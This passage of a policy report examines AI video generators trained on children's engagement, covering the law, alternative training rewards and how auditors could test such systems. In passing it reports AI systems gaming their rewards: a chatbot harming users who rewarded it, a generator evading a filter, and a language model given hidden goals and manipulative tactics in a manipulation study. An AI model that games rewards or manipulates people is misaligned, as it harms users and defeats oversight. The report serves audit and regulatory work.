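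China has the most direct rule. Since 2021, its law on the protection of minors has barred companies from offering them online products or services that induce addiction. China has also limited minors' online gaming to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI characters that would prohibit making addiction a design goal and require a guardian's consent before a minor could use one for emotional companionship. A generator trained only to keep children watching would be hard to reconcile with such rules. Much would depend on what officials counted as addiction, and companies might have little chance to challenge their decisions.

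### What remains lawful

These laws don't stop a person from making more of whatever gets views, as long as the videos are not themselves harmful or deceptive. For example, a creator who notices that ducks get more views may put ducks in the next hundred nursery rhymes. A studio may make a cartoon with AI, test it on children with their parents' consent, and shorten the scenes that bore them, much as the producers of *Sesame Street* tested and edited their show. It may also train a generator on data about how well children understand a story, if it handles that data lawfully.

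The law generally allows a platform to train a generator on adults' watch time and show the resulting videos to children. In the EU, the platform would have to stop showing them if they exploited the children's age and were likely to harm them significantly. The largest platforms would also have to assess that risk beforehand. In the United States, the platform could probably show the videos unless a court found their design negligent or a state law applied to the feed. An app that showed only its own cartoons would face fewer rules in most of these places, even though its main audience might be small children.

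The need to prove harm also gives companies a reason not to look for it. A company that never asks parents about their children's bedtimes has no damaging figures for a regulator or a jury to find. The EU and the UK reduce this problem by requiring companies to assess risks. But the EU requires this only of the largest platforms, and a company that assesses its own generator can choose questions it expects to answer well.

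## What could replace engagement as the target?

A company that stopped training its generator on children's watch time would still need to choose a training target. It could leave out children's reactions, or collect a better signal, such as a parent's rating or a child's test score. Alternatively, it could keep watch time as the target but limit how far training may change the generator.

| Option | What it measures | How it could go wrong | Main cost |
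|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out minors' data | Adults' reactions, or nothing | Hooks that work on adults may work on children too | Checking ages, and not learning what children dislike |
| Surveys of children or parents | An opinion of the video | Videos that only look educational | Very few answers |
| Behaviour after viewing | Returning, sharing or watching more | Cliffhangers | Waiting for the behaviour |
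| Learning tests | What the child can do later | Drilling the test questions | Testing hundreds of children |
| Expert standards | Qualities an expert can see | Copying the surface of good videos | Experts' time |
| Limit on training | Distance from the original generator | Harmful changes that fit within the limit | Blocks improvements too |

Almost all the field evidence on these options comes from ranking systems, which choose among existing videos. A generator could exploit the same scores more thoroughly because it can tailor new videos to them.

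### One counting video, three scores

Suppose a company's generator has made a two-minute video of ten ducks waddling into a pond while a voice counts them. The company shows three new versions to similar groups of four-year-olds. In the splash version, each duck lands with a crash and a burst of confetti. The tidy version has soft music, neat captions and an opening message about early maths. In the waiting version, the voice pauses before each number so the child can say it. A week later, a researcher asks each child to hand over seven blocks from a pile. The results below are invented.

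| Version | Watch time | Parents' rating out of 5 | Children who hand over seven blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Splash | 105 seconds | 3.4 | 32% |
| Tidy | 80 seconds | 4.6 | 35% |
| Waiting | 70 seconds | 4.0 | 48% |

If watch time were the reward, the next video would have bigger crashes, and perhaps fewer numbers to make room for them. With parents' ratings as the reward, it would have more captions and assurances about learning, which parents notice but most four-year-olds can't read. With the counting test, it would have longer pauses, or more practice with the numbers that children get wrong. But if the researcher always asked for seven blocks, the generator could do well by drilling the number seven, so the questions would have to vary.

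The company would also need to test about 220 children for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 35 and 48 percent. Click data is much easier to collect, and ByteDance used it to gather a million pairs of advertisements in a month.

A company could combine the scores. It might require a video to hold children for at least 60 seconds, then choose the video with the best test results from those that pass. All three versions pass, and the waiting version wins. Watch time would then only screen out videos that children ignore, and holding children for longer than 60 seconds would give a video no advantage.

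No company seems to have published a trial of a generator trained to improve children's learning. In Xu's trials, planned questions improved children's understanding of a story, so such training could plausibly lead to something useful.

### Asking viewers

Kuaishou has tried asking viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this one-click question, which appeared below the video and let viewers answer that they were satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. It was shown on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those who saw it clicked, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views. The median AI-made children's video in Mintz and Bozzi's sample had about 2,500 views, so it would usually get no answers, and the system has to learn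 from answers about many other videos.

In a seven-day A/B test, using survey answers in ranking reduced dissatisfied responses by 0.65 percent in one setting and 1.13 percent in another. Retention, or how much people keep coming back, rose by about 0.04 percent in both, and watch time rose by roughly half a percent. A platform can therefore use survey answers in ranking without reducing viewing.

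It is less clear how far the survey moved the system away from engagement. Li and colleagues checked that the answers were valid by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. But the more closely survey answers match watch time, the less they can correct it. The question also appeared only after seven seconds or half the video, so it missed viewers who left sooner, whose answers could be the most important ones for a frightening cartoon.

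The word "satisfaction" can also come to mean engagement again. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which builds on Kuaishou's survey method, counts watch time and time in the app among its "user satisfaction metrics".

Other platforms have had similar difficulties. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation. The wording of survey questions mattered a lot, and people rarely chose anything below four on five-point scales.

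A generator trained on parents' answers to "Did your child enjoy this?" could be quite different from one trained on their answers to "Would you choose this again?" A parent who needed to cook dinner might give a high rating to anything that kept the child quiet. No platform seems to have published a test of training on parents' ratings.

A company could ask teenagers the next morning whether the previous night's videos had been worth their time. Their answers would be closer than engagement to what the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls "long-term user value", meaning results that fit what people want when they think ahead. A four-year-old rarely thinks that far ahead, so an adult would have to judge whether the videos were worth her time.

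### Quality scores

The best evidence that a platform can prioritize quality without losing engagement in the long run comes from long-running tests. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook ran the opposite test, removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

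Platforms often decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. In both cases, deciding that early would probably have led to the wrong choice, even by the companies' own commercial standards. The results concern users in general, and quality may not be as profitable with preschoolers, who are less likely to leave because a video is bad.

For children's videos, experts could check whether the story makes sense and whether the numbers in a counting scene match the ducks on screen. ByteDance's reward for human standards shows that a generator can learn from such judgements. The generator could also learn to get around them, as the booking chatbot got around its filter. For example, a generator penalised for loud crashes might use sudden silences instead.

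Experts can also be wrong about what children take in, as the producers of *The Electric Company* learned from eye tracking. Expert standards would need occasional checks against tests of what children actually learn.

### Rewarding what happens after the click

Another approach is to measure what viewers do next. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test on Pinterest, a site where people save pictures and ideas, with about 12 million users in each group. Training the recommender on return visits to saved items raised clicks on those return visits by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. Going back to a saved recipe is a fairly good sign that it was useful, but a child may go back to a cartoon because they loved it or only to find out what happens.

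Kuaishou uses a shorter delay for its notifications, the messages that invite people back to the app. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, explain that training on clicks alone led to clickbait. Their system, which picks existing videos and makes no new ones, therefore also learns from the videos a person watches after opening a notification. Each video earns or loses points:

- two points if the viewer plays it for long enough to count, visits its maker's profile or lingers over the comments;
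- one point for a like, follow, share or comment;
- minus two for a very short play, minus five for a dislike and minus ten for a report.

Each video's score is the sum of the points for what the viewer does with it. Suppose a teenager opens a notification, plays one video and likes it (3 points), plays another (2) and skips a third (−2). The average is 1. Training makes the system more likely to recommend the two videos that scored above average and less likely to recommend the one she skipped. Because each video is compared only with others from the same session, a session does not earn extra points merely for being long.

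Kuaishou's new system still increased time in the app over the old one, by 0.095 percent before the company added this step and by 0.145 percent afterwards. The gain in daily users went from 0.126 to 0.153 percent. Liang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these small differences. Sharing of the recommended videos rose by 7.57 percent compared with training on clicks alone.

The points discourage misleading notifications, since someone who feels cheated will probably leave the video quickly. But nearly all of the points come from engagement, so training a generator on them would reward moving the tricks from the title into the video. For example, a cartoon that always stops just before the dog reaches the ball could earn two points per episode. Sharing is also an uncertain sign of quality, and several of the workshop's participants had found that widely reshared posts tended to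 be worse.

The method would help least with the youngest viewers. A preschooler is unlikely to visit a profile or report a video, so her score would mostly depend on whether she kept watching, which is a cruder form of watch time.

In all these platform tests, the signal the company adopted was eventually associated with more activity of some kind. If a signal helped children sleep but reduced viewing, a company might have dropped it after an A/B test, so the published record can't show how many such signals exist.

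### Limiting how far training can go

A company could keep the same reward but limit how far training moves the model from its starting version. The KL penalty in Meta's ad generator discourages this movement, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. A hard limit would stop training once the KL divergence between the two versions reached a fixed value.

Suppose 1 percent of the original generator's cartoons are frightening, and these hold children's attention longest. Training could raise their share to at most about 8 percent with a KL limit of 0.1, or about 36 percent with a limit of 1. The same limits would apply to videos that teach counting and wait for the child to answer, because KL divergence measures how much the output has changed, regardless of whether it has improved.

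The starting point for measuring change also has to stay fixed. In Kuaishou's survey system, the reference model keeps learning from new answers, because Li and colleagues found that a frozen one would soon be out of date. The notification system has no KL penalty, since its ordinary training on clicks already keeps it stable. Both choices make sense for following viewers' changing interests. But if developers measured a children's generator each month against the previous month's version, it could stay within the limit every month and still end up far from where it began.

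### Leaving children's reactions out

Excluding minors' data would make it harder for the generator to single out easily frightened children, but it would not provide a better target than engagement.

A 2020 experiment offers a rough comparison. Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered mainly by time instead of predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The usual feeds also used quality scores, so the experiment removed some of the protection against these sources along with the engagement ranking. A children's platform could have the same problem if it dropped watch time as its target and put nothing in its place.

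A company could also follow an exclusion rule while defeating its purpose. It might train the generator only on data from adults, then have an employee rewrite the prompts each morning based on children's viewing figures. Children's reactions would still shape the videos through the employee's edits.

### Should the law ban it?

The closest political proposals, such as the European Parliament's call for a ban, concern engagement-based recommendations, not generators. *Children protection online in the EU* (2025), by the European consumer group BEUC, calls for companies to turn these recommendations off for minors by default. Defaults can make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, whereas 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

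The argument for extending a ban to generators is fairly strong. Small children can't judge whether their reactions to a video are being used against them, and the company decides what counts as "satisfaction" or "quality". If regulators wait for proof of harm, a generation of children may be harmed first. A ban would also mean that parents don't need to understand reward models.

Opponents reply that the same data can serve very different purposes. *Personalization and Youth Online* (Hales and Hawkins, 2026) compares an education platform that tracks finished lessons to choose the next exercise with a social media platform that tracks every pause to maximize viewing. It cites research in which teaching adapted to a student's level generally worked better than the same lessons for everyone. Broad limits on data could take away adaptive lessons, along with captions that appear automatically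 for a child who is hard of hearing.

They can also cite what happened after YouTube's 2019 settlement over children's privacy. From January 2020, YouTube restricted personalized advertising and features such as subscriber notifications on videos made for children. *COPPAcalypse?* compared children's channels with others among 5,066 top American channels. Makers of children's videos produced 18 percent less content, and views of their channels fell by 20 percent. The share of original content fell by 9 percent, manual captioning by 28 percent and viewers' ratings by 9 percent. Johnson's *COPPAcalypse*, a presentation of earlier results, found a similar fall in the number of educational videos.

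This is good evidence that restrictions can leave children with fewer and worse videos, but much weaker evidence against a ban on training. The settlement both reduced advertising income and removed useful features, and a training ban would not have to do either. The study also did not measure what children learned or what they did with the time they no longer spent watching.

Fairplay's *What the YouTube changes mean for kids* questions whether less content is a loss. It argues that children don't need an endless supply of ad-funded videos, and that public money should support programmes without advertising. If governments provided that money, it would answer the objection about quality, but a ban alone would not create those programmes.

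Much of the disagreement depends on what a ban would cover. A ban on using any reaction from a child would rule out the counting test as well as watch time. It could even stop a studio from checking, as the makers of *Sesame Street* did, whether children had understood a lesson. A narrower ban could forbid rewards that rise with minors' viewing time or return visits but allow tests of understanding with parents' consent. The European Commission (2025) already makes a similar distinction in its guidelines on protecting minors, advising against persuasive features "aimed predominantly at engagement".

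The narrower ban seems better, because it would stop the most worrying kind of training without stopping companies from finding out whether their videos teach anything. It would be harder to enforce, though, because a company could call watch time a measure of "attention to the lesson", and a regulator would have to look at the reward itself to see what it actually measures.

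## How could such a system be audited?

A regulator can examine a company's reward only if the company cooperates or the law compels it to. The videos are easier to examine, because a researcher can open an account and record what arrives. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and compare what a platform shows each of them. Researchers have already learned much about young people's feeds this way. Such audits would work less well on a feed that generates a different video for every child, so an auditor would also need to look inside the company.

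### Two audits of TikTok

The ban on profiled advertising to minors in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a video only if somebody paid the platform to promote it. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested the practical effect of this limit using pairs of TikTok accounts. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, but one had the birth date of a 16- or 17-year-old and the other that of a 20- or 21-year-old. For an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, software watched, liked and saved every video that matched the account's interest and skipped the rest.

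The researchers dropped one of the four pairs, whose interest was politics, because its feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes that their classifier handled badly. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos. An AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising of some kind, and two researchers who checked 113 videos agreed with its classifications about nine times in ten.

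The team measured profiling as the percentage of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the percentage on the same topic among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For example, the minor interested in beauty saw 148 promotions that nobody had paid TikTok to show, such as influencers' recommendations and brands' own posts. Of these, 136 (92 percent) were about beauty, compared with 5 of the 89 (6 percent) that the other two minors saw, so the profiling effect was 86 percentage points.

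The three minors saw only 28 paid advertisements, while the adults saw 515, and there was no consistent sign of profiling, so TikTok seemed to follow the ban. For the other promotions, which mostly had no label, the profiling effect for minors was between 84 and 93 points.

Solarova and colleagues describe this as five to eight times stronger than the effect for adults' paid advertisements, but that compares two kinds of advertising. For unpaid promotions, the adults' figures were 60 to 87 points, not far below the minors'. TikTok's recommender probably treated these promotions like any other video, whatever the viewer's age. That still leaves a gap in the law, although it is less alarming than a system that singles out minors. The study also used only one account for each age and interest, so it could not measure how much two identical accounts would have differed by chance.

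The simulated teenagers were simpler than real ones. Each had a single interest and a new account, and the birth date was TikTok's only indication of their age. They also used TikTok's website, whereas real teenagers mostly use the phone app. Most earlier audits also used the website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026).

*When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) used a phone to study the restricted version of TikTok for American children under 13, where users can like or report a video but cannot search, comment or post publicly. The team ran 19 accounts and labelled 1,471 views of 485 different videos by hand. They counted a video as child-directed if it met any of four criteria based on COPPA, such as showing characters or activities that appeal to children. Of the 485 videos, 401 (83 percent) met none of the criteria.

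The 83 percent were not necessarily unsuitable. The most common category was nature, and a video of a waterfall can suit a seven-year-old without being aimed at her. Only nine videos, about 2 percent, had inappropriate content, mostly in the lyrics of the background music. Figueira and colleagues worry that bored children will lie about their age and move to the main app. That is plausible, but the study did not follow any children to see whether they do.

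### When every child gets a different video

The Kids Mode audit worked partly because TikTok draws on a shared catalogue. When the team ran three accounts side by side, with different ages or names, between 49 and 81 percent of the videos appeared on all three, so one account could represent many. The app did not provide links to videos, so the software looked for each clip on its maker's public profile by matching the number of likes. It could not identify 33 of the 1,471 videos, in some cases probably because the maker had deleted the original.

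A video generated for one child has no public profile, no likes to match and no other viewers. If the platform deletes it after she watches it, nobody can check an auditor's description of it. The auditor would have to record everything as it played, and another team repeating the audit would see different videos. Both teams could count how often a feature such as a cliffhanger appeared, but neither could reproduce a particular finding.

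Existing systems do not go quite this far. Kuaishou stores its generated ads and shows the same ad to people with similar predicted tastes, so an auditor with enough accounts would see some of them more than once.

Making a simulated child behave in a way that brings out the harm is harder. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes how researchers trained 25 accounts to seem left- or right-leaning, then checked whether TikTok's recommendations leaned the same way. They retrained the accounts that failed this check and excluded those that failed again. This is sensible when researchers know what successful training looks like. But nobody knows what a generator would show a child it had identified as easy to frighten, so an auditor who saw nothing wrong could not tell whether the generator was harmless or the simulated child was unconvincing.

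Platforms can also react unexpectedly to a simulated child. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) simulated children using YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where parents fear that the site encourages their children to speak Russian. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts. An auditor who assumed that watching one type of video always leads to more recommendations of that type would have designed the wrong test.

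An auditor's fake accounts can also affect the system under study. Solarova and colleagues limited the number of accounts they used because the accounts' views and likes count towards a video's totals. In a trained loop, those reactions could become training data. An auditor who ran hundreds of accounts that watched and liked frightening cartoons might train the generator to make them.

Auditors could avoid some of these problems by asking real families to donate recordings of what their children see. Radesky's lab already collects links from toddlers' YouTube histories, but to study videos made for one child, it would need the videos themselves. Families who volunteer may also supervise their children more closely than other families do.

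### How many videos would an auditor need?

In the simulated therapy experiment, the chatbot learned to harm the 2 percent of users who rewarded it for doing so. Suppose a video generator similarly targets 2 percent of its viewers, and 10 percent of the videos it makes for them are harmful, while none of the videos it makes for other viewers are. If all viewers watch the same number of videos, the harmful share of all videos watched is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent.

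The chance of finding at least one harmful video in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the harmful share. To make that chance 95 percent, the auditor needs

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.002, the auditor would need about 1,500 videos. If the auditor could sample only from the targeted viewers, p would be 0.1 and 29 videos would be enough.

Reviewing 1,500 videos is manageable. Two members of Figueira's team each spent about 23 hours checking and labelling almost that many. However, the formula is for videos from 1,500 separate viewers, whereas a sock-puppet audit collects many videos from a few accounts. The table shows what happens if each account has a 2 percent chance of falling into the targeted group.

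| How the auditor collects 1,500 videos | Chance of seeing at least one harmful video |
|---|---:|
| 1 from each of 1,500 viewers | 95% |
| 10 from each of 150 viewers | 86% |
| 50 from each of 30 viewers | 45% |
| 500 from each of 3 viewers | 6% |

The three minors in Solarova and colleagues' audit saw a total of 2,395 videos. That was enough to measure how TikTok treats a typical teenager with a strong interest, but the audit would probably have missed a harm that affects one viewer in 50. An auditor collecting 50 videos per account would need about 150 accounts for a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The Kids Mode audit took 2.7 hours to collect 50 videos, so at that speed the recording would take roughly 400 hours.

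One harmful video would not prove targeting, since any generator makes occasional mistakes. If 10 percent of the videos shown to one group were harmful, compared with 1 percent for everyone else, an auditor would need about 100 videos from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This is easy for an auditor who knows which viewers to compare. An outsider wouldn't know that, but the company's records might show which groups to check.

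EU audit rules leave room for both kinds of sample. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors must justify the size and method of their samples and try to reduce the risk of missing a problem. It also distinguishes samples taken before a platform's moderation from those taken after. For a generator, samples taken before moderation would show what training is pushing it to make, and samples taken after would show what children receive. If frightening videos became more common before the filter but stayed rare after it, the company would have an early warning that it was relying more on the filter.

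### Testing the reward and the generator

An auditor with access to a company whose generator makes cartoons for children aged four to seven would first write down exactly what the company trains the generator to do: the formula for the reward, the weight of each part, whose reactions the company used and when it collected them. A summary such as "the reward includes quality" would not be enough. In Kuaishou's reward, for example, it would hide the fact that the minimum for quality applies to only one of the models. The auditor should also recalculate the reward for a few hundred videos from the original logs, which would reveal whether a measure called "attention to the lesson" was equal to watch time.

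Next, the auditor can test the reward model without showing anything to a child. For 200 cartoons, an animator makes a second version that differs in one hook. For example, the dog reaches the ball in one version, and the other stops just before. The reward model scores both. If the unfinished versions scored 0.4 higher on average (an invented figure), the rule that Meta used for pairs of advertisements would give them a predicted win rate of σ(0.4), or about 60 percent of comparisons.

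That preference looks small, but with a KL penalty of strength 0.2, training could multiply the ratio of unfinished to finished endings by about 7.4. The auditor could repeat the test with louder noises, faster cuts and frightened faces, and with features that should help children, such as a pause for them to answer. If the reward model scored videos lower for including the pause, the auditor would have found a problem before the generator made any new videos.

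Matched pairs can reveal only the hooks that somebody thinks to test, so the auditor also needs to examine the generator's output. The company should keep every released version of the generator, and the auditor should give each version the same requests, then have reviewers judge the cartoons without knowing which version made them.

Comparing each new version with the original can reveal a gradual change that comparisons between neighbouring versions miss. Suppose the share of frightening cartoons grows by 30 percent with each update, from 1.0 percent in the original to 1.3, 1.7, 2.2 and finally 2.9 percent. With 1,000 cartoons from each version, an auditor who compared only neighbouring versions would first see an increase from 10 frightening cartoons to 13, which chance could easily produce. Comparing the latest version with the original would show an increase from 10 to 29. If the true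 share had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

Inside access also helps with the fake child problem, because the auditor can change the generator's inputs directly instead of running an account and hoping that the system draws the right conclusion. A system like Kuaishou's takes a viewer's history and age as inputs. The auditor could change only the age, or add ten replays of frightening scenes to an otherwise ordinary history, and see whether the next cartoon becomes more frightening.

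### Measuring the effect on children

Counting hooks does not show how they affect people. The best recent evidence for this comes from a study of chatbots, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read a set of cards. Afterwards the researchers asked for their view again and tested whether they would act on it, for instance by giving up part of their payment to try the fictitious supplement.

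The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. With that instruction, 30.3 percent of its replies in the policy conversations contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8 percent without it. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or acted, and both had more effect than the cards on most measures.

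An auditor who only counted tactics would have wrongly expected a large difference in effect. One version did manipulate people much more often, which an auditor who only measured changes of mind would have missed. An audit of a children's system needs to measure both the tactics and their effects. A cartoon with many cliffhangers may do little harm, and a child may lose sleep watching a gentle one for three hours.

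The control group's cards were also one-sided, which helped the researchers separate the effect of talking to the model from the effect of hearing only one side. A fair audit would likewise compare a tuned cartoon generator with an untuned one, because a comparison with no cartoons at all would mix the effect of tuning with the effect of watching anything.

The results varied considerably with the setting. On health, people who talked to a model that had not been instructed to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations, where software played the human, than with real people. A company therefore could not safely test its cartoons only on American children or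 only on simulated ones.

The experiments are a limited guide to children's media. The participants came from crowd-working sites, so they were presumably adults, and each had only one short conversation. Some may have changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons. Google DeepMind was also testing its own model.

To measure the long-term effect, the company could randomly keep some children on the untuned generator. The test should last at least several months, because short tests of quality ranking gave misleading results. Someone outside the company should choose the measures of wellbeing, such as understanding and sleep, before seeing any results.

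Averages would hide much of the harm. If tuning lowered the wellbeing of only 2 percent of children, by half a standard deviation, the auditor would need about 157,000 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall in the average. If the auditor could identify the affected children in advance, 63 in each group would be enough for the same chance of detecting the harm.

The auditor should therefore break down the results by age and by likely signs of vulnerability, such as a history of watching late at night. The auditor has to choose these groups before looking at the results. If the auditor tests 20 independent groups and there is no real effect in any of them, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear statistically significant.

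Privacy rules make it harder to break down results by age. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms not to store a user's estimated age permanently merely because they have a duty to protect minors. A practical answer is to recruit families who agree to take part and ask the parents for their children's ages.

### Keeping the evidence

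Auditors need to be able to see the videos, so for each one the company should keep the finished file, the instructions that produced it, the version of the generator, the reward predicted for the video and the child's reaction. To save space, the company could keep the instructions instead of the finished file and regenerate the video on request, but only if it also keeps the exact software and random settings.

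An audit doesn't require keeping every video. Suppose 500,000 children each get 20 new videos a day. A random 1 percent of those 10 million videos would be enough to estimate how common a problem is, but it would contain only scattered moments from any one child's viewing. Keeping every video shown to a random 1 percent of the children would take the same amount of storage, and auditors could then see whether a particular child's cartoons became more frightening over time. If the system targeted 2 percent of all the children, about 100 of them would be among the 5,000 sampled.

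Complete records are also much more intrusive. Removing a child's name may not be enough to protect their privacy, because a month of cartoons about thunderstorms and a new baby could reveal what is happening at home. American law forbids companies to keep children's data indefinitely. The company could delete the link to each child after a fixed period and keep most of the videos longer. Outside auditors could work on the company's computers without taking copies away.

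These records would also make it harder for a company to cheat. If it knew which accounts belonged to an auditor, it could show those accounts videos from the untuned generator. Records of what ordinary children received would reveal the difference, provided the company had not chosen which records to keep.

### What the law lets auditors see

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must also give data to researchers and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, to the list of these platforms in August 2026. A smaller children's app would not have these duties.

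The audits have so far been better at checking paperwork than algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024. The auditors followed a general standard whose methods come from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods work much better for an accounting system that stays the same until somebody changes it than for a generator that the company retrains every week. Auditors also tested the same legal duties in quite different ways on different platforms, often with little technical depth.

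Auditors cannot safely rely on a platform's own explanations instead of testing the system. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites a study in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never left a comment.

The latest reports cover both children and AI more than earlier ones did. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection with the Commission's guidelines. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. It was unclear what share of all the AI-made videos on TikTok this represented, so the figure does not show how many went unlabelled. None of the published audits appears to have examined a generator trained on engagement.

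Researchers can also apply through a national regulator for data that platforms do not publish. The regulator decides whether they and their project qualify. This route opened only in October 2025, and there seems to be no public count of approved requests. At a conference in September 2026, the social scientist Katrin Weller discussed access under the Act, which Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summed up as "helpful, but not a perfect solution".

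Auditing is difficult partly because the Act never defines "data". According to a summary of Annabell (2026), *Regulating a floating signifier*, platforms interpret the word narrowly, as anonymous totals in datasets they have prepared in advance. Such totals might show that average viewing rose by two minutes, but not which children received the frightening cartoons, and they would not include the cartoons themselves.

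The Act separately gives researchers access to public data. Solarova and colleagues argue that this provision also lets them run artificial accounts to study serious risks, even when a platform's terms forbid it. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. However, the provision probably doesn't cover a cartoon that only one child ever sees, because such a cartoon is hardly public.

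In Britain, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from companies covered by the Online Safety Act. It can require a company to demonstrate its algorithms or run a test while Ofcom's staff watch remotely, and can appoint an outside expert to write a report at the company's expense. These powers would suit the matched-pair test well. However, the Act mostly concerns videos that users share, so a company might dispute whether Ofcom's powers extend to cartoons the company generates itself.

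The visible results so far are mainly penalties for providing inaccurate information or none at all. In 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million, under an earlier law, for giving it inaccurate information about parental controls. In 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to a request. Ofcom does not appear to have published any test of a generator's effect on children.

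British researchers have no working equivalent of the EU's route. A 2025 law allows the government to create one, but ministers still have to decide the details. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recommends clearer rules for collecting public data, easier ways for people to donate their own, and an independent body that could obtain data from platforms. The first two could begin soon, but only the third would give researchers access to a company's training logs. In the United States, senators have reintroduced a bill on researchers' access, but it has not passed.

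### Testing on children

Platforms already run A/B tests on their users, often without anything like the ethical review a university would require. If a company can show a generator's cartoons to millions of children, it would be odd to forbid an independent test of the same cartoons as too risky.

An auditor should not frighten children to find out whether fear keeps them watching. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used small stakes and invented products, and afterwards explained the deception to participants, which would not work with a four-year-old who couldn't understand the explanation. An auditor can first learn a good deal from the reward model and the saved videos, without involving children. After that, the most defensible experiment is to move some children from a version already in use to one that is probably gentler.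 The researchers should get parents' consent and stop whenever a child is upset or wants to do something else.

### Trade secrets and auditors' fees

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods secret. A competitor could learn a lot from the exact weights in a reward, and under the Digital Services Act a platform can ask a regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets. But a regulator can see the weights in confidence, and the public can learn, for example, that a generator makes three times as many frightening cartoons as it did a year ago without seeing the weights.

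The auditor should also make new pairs of cartoons for each audit and publish them only afterwards. If the company knew in advance which 200 pairs the auditor would use, it could train the reward model to score those pairs correctly without changing how it scores other cartoons.

Payment is a harder problem, because a platform chooses and pays the firm that audits it. The Digital Services Act bars fees that depend on the result, restricts other work for the same client and limits a firm to ten consecutive years. A firm that wants to keep its client for those ten years still has a reason to be lenient.

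An auditor does not always give in to that temptation. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. That is encouraging, but anyone who visits the site can see whether it checks ages. An auditor who overlooked harm to 2 percent of a generator's viewers would be much less likely to be caught.

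*Beyond the Checkbox* mentions rotating auditors, publicly funded audit bodies and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives. For a system that generates content for children, a regulator could choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company, so an auditor who found a problem would not have to worry about losing the client.
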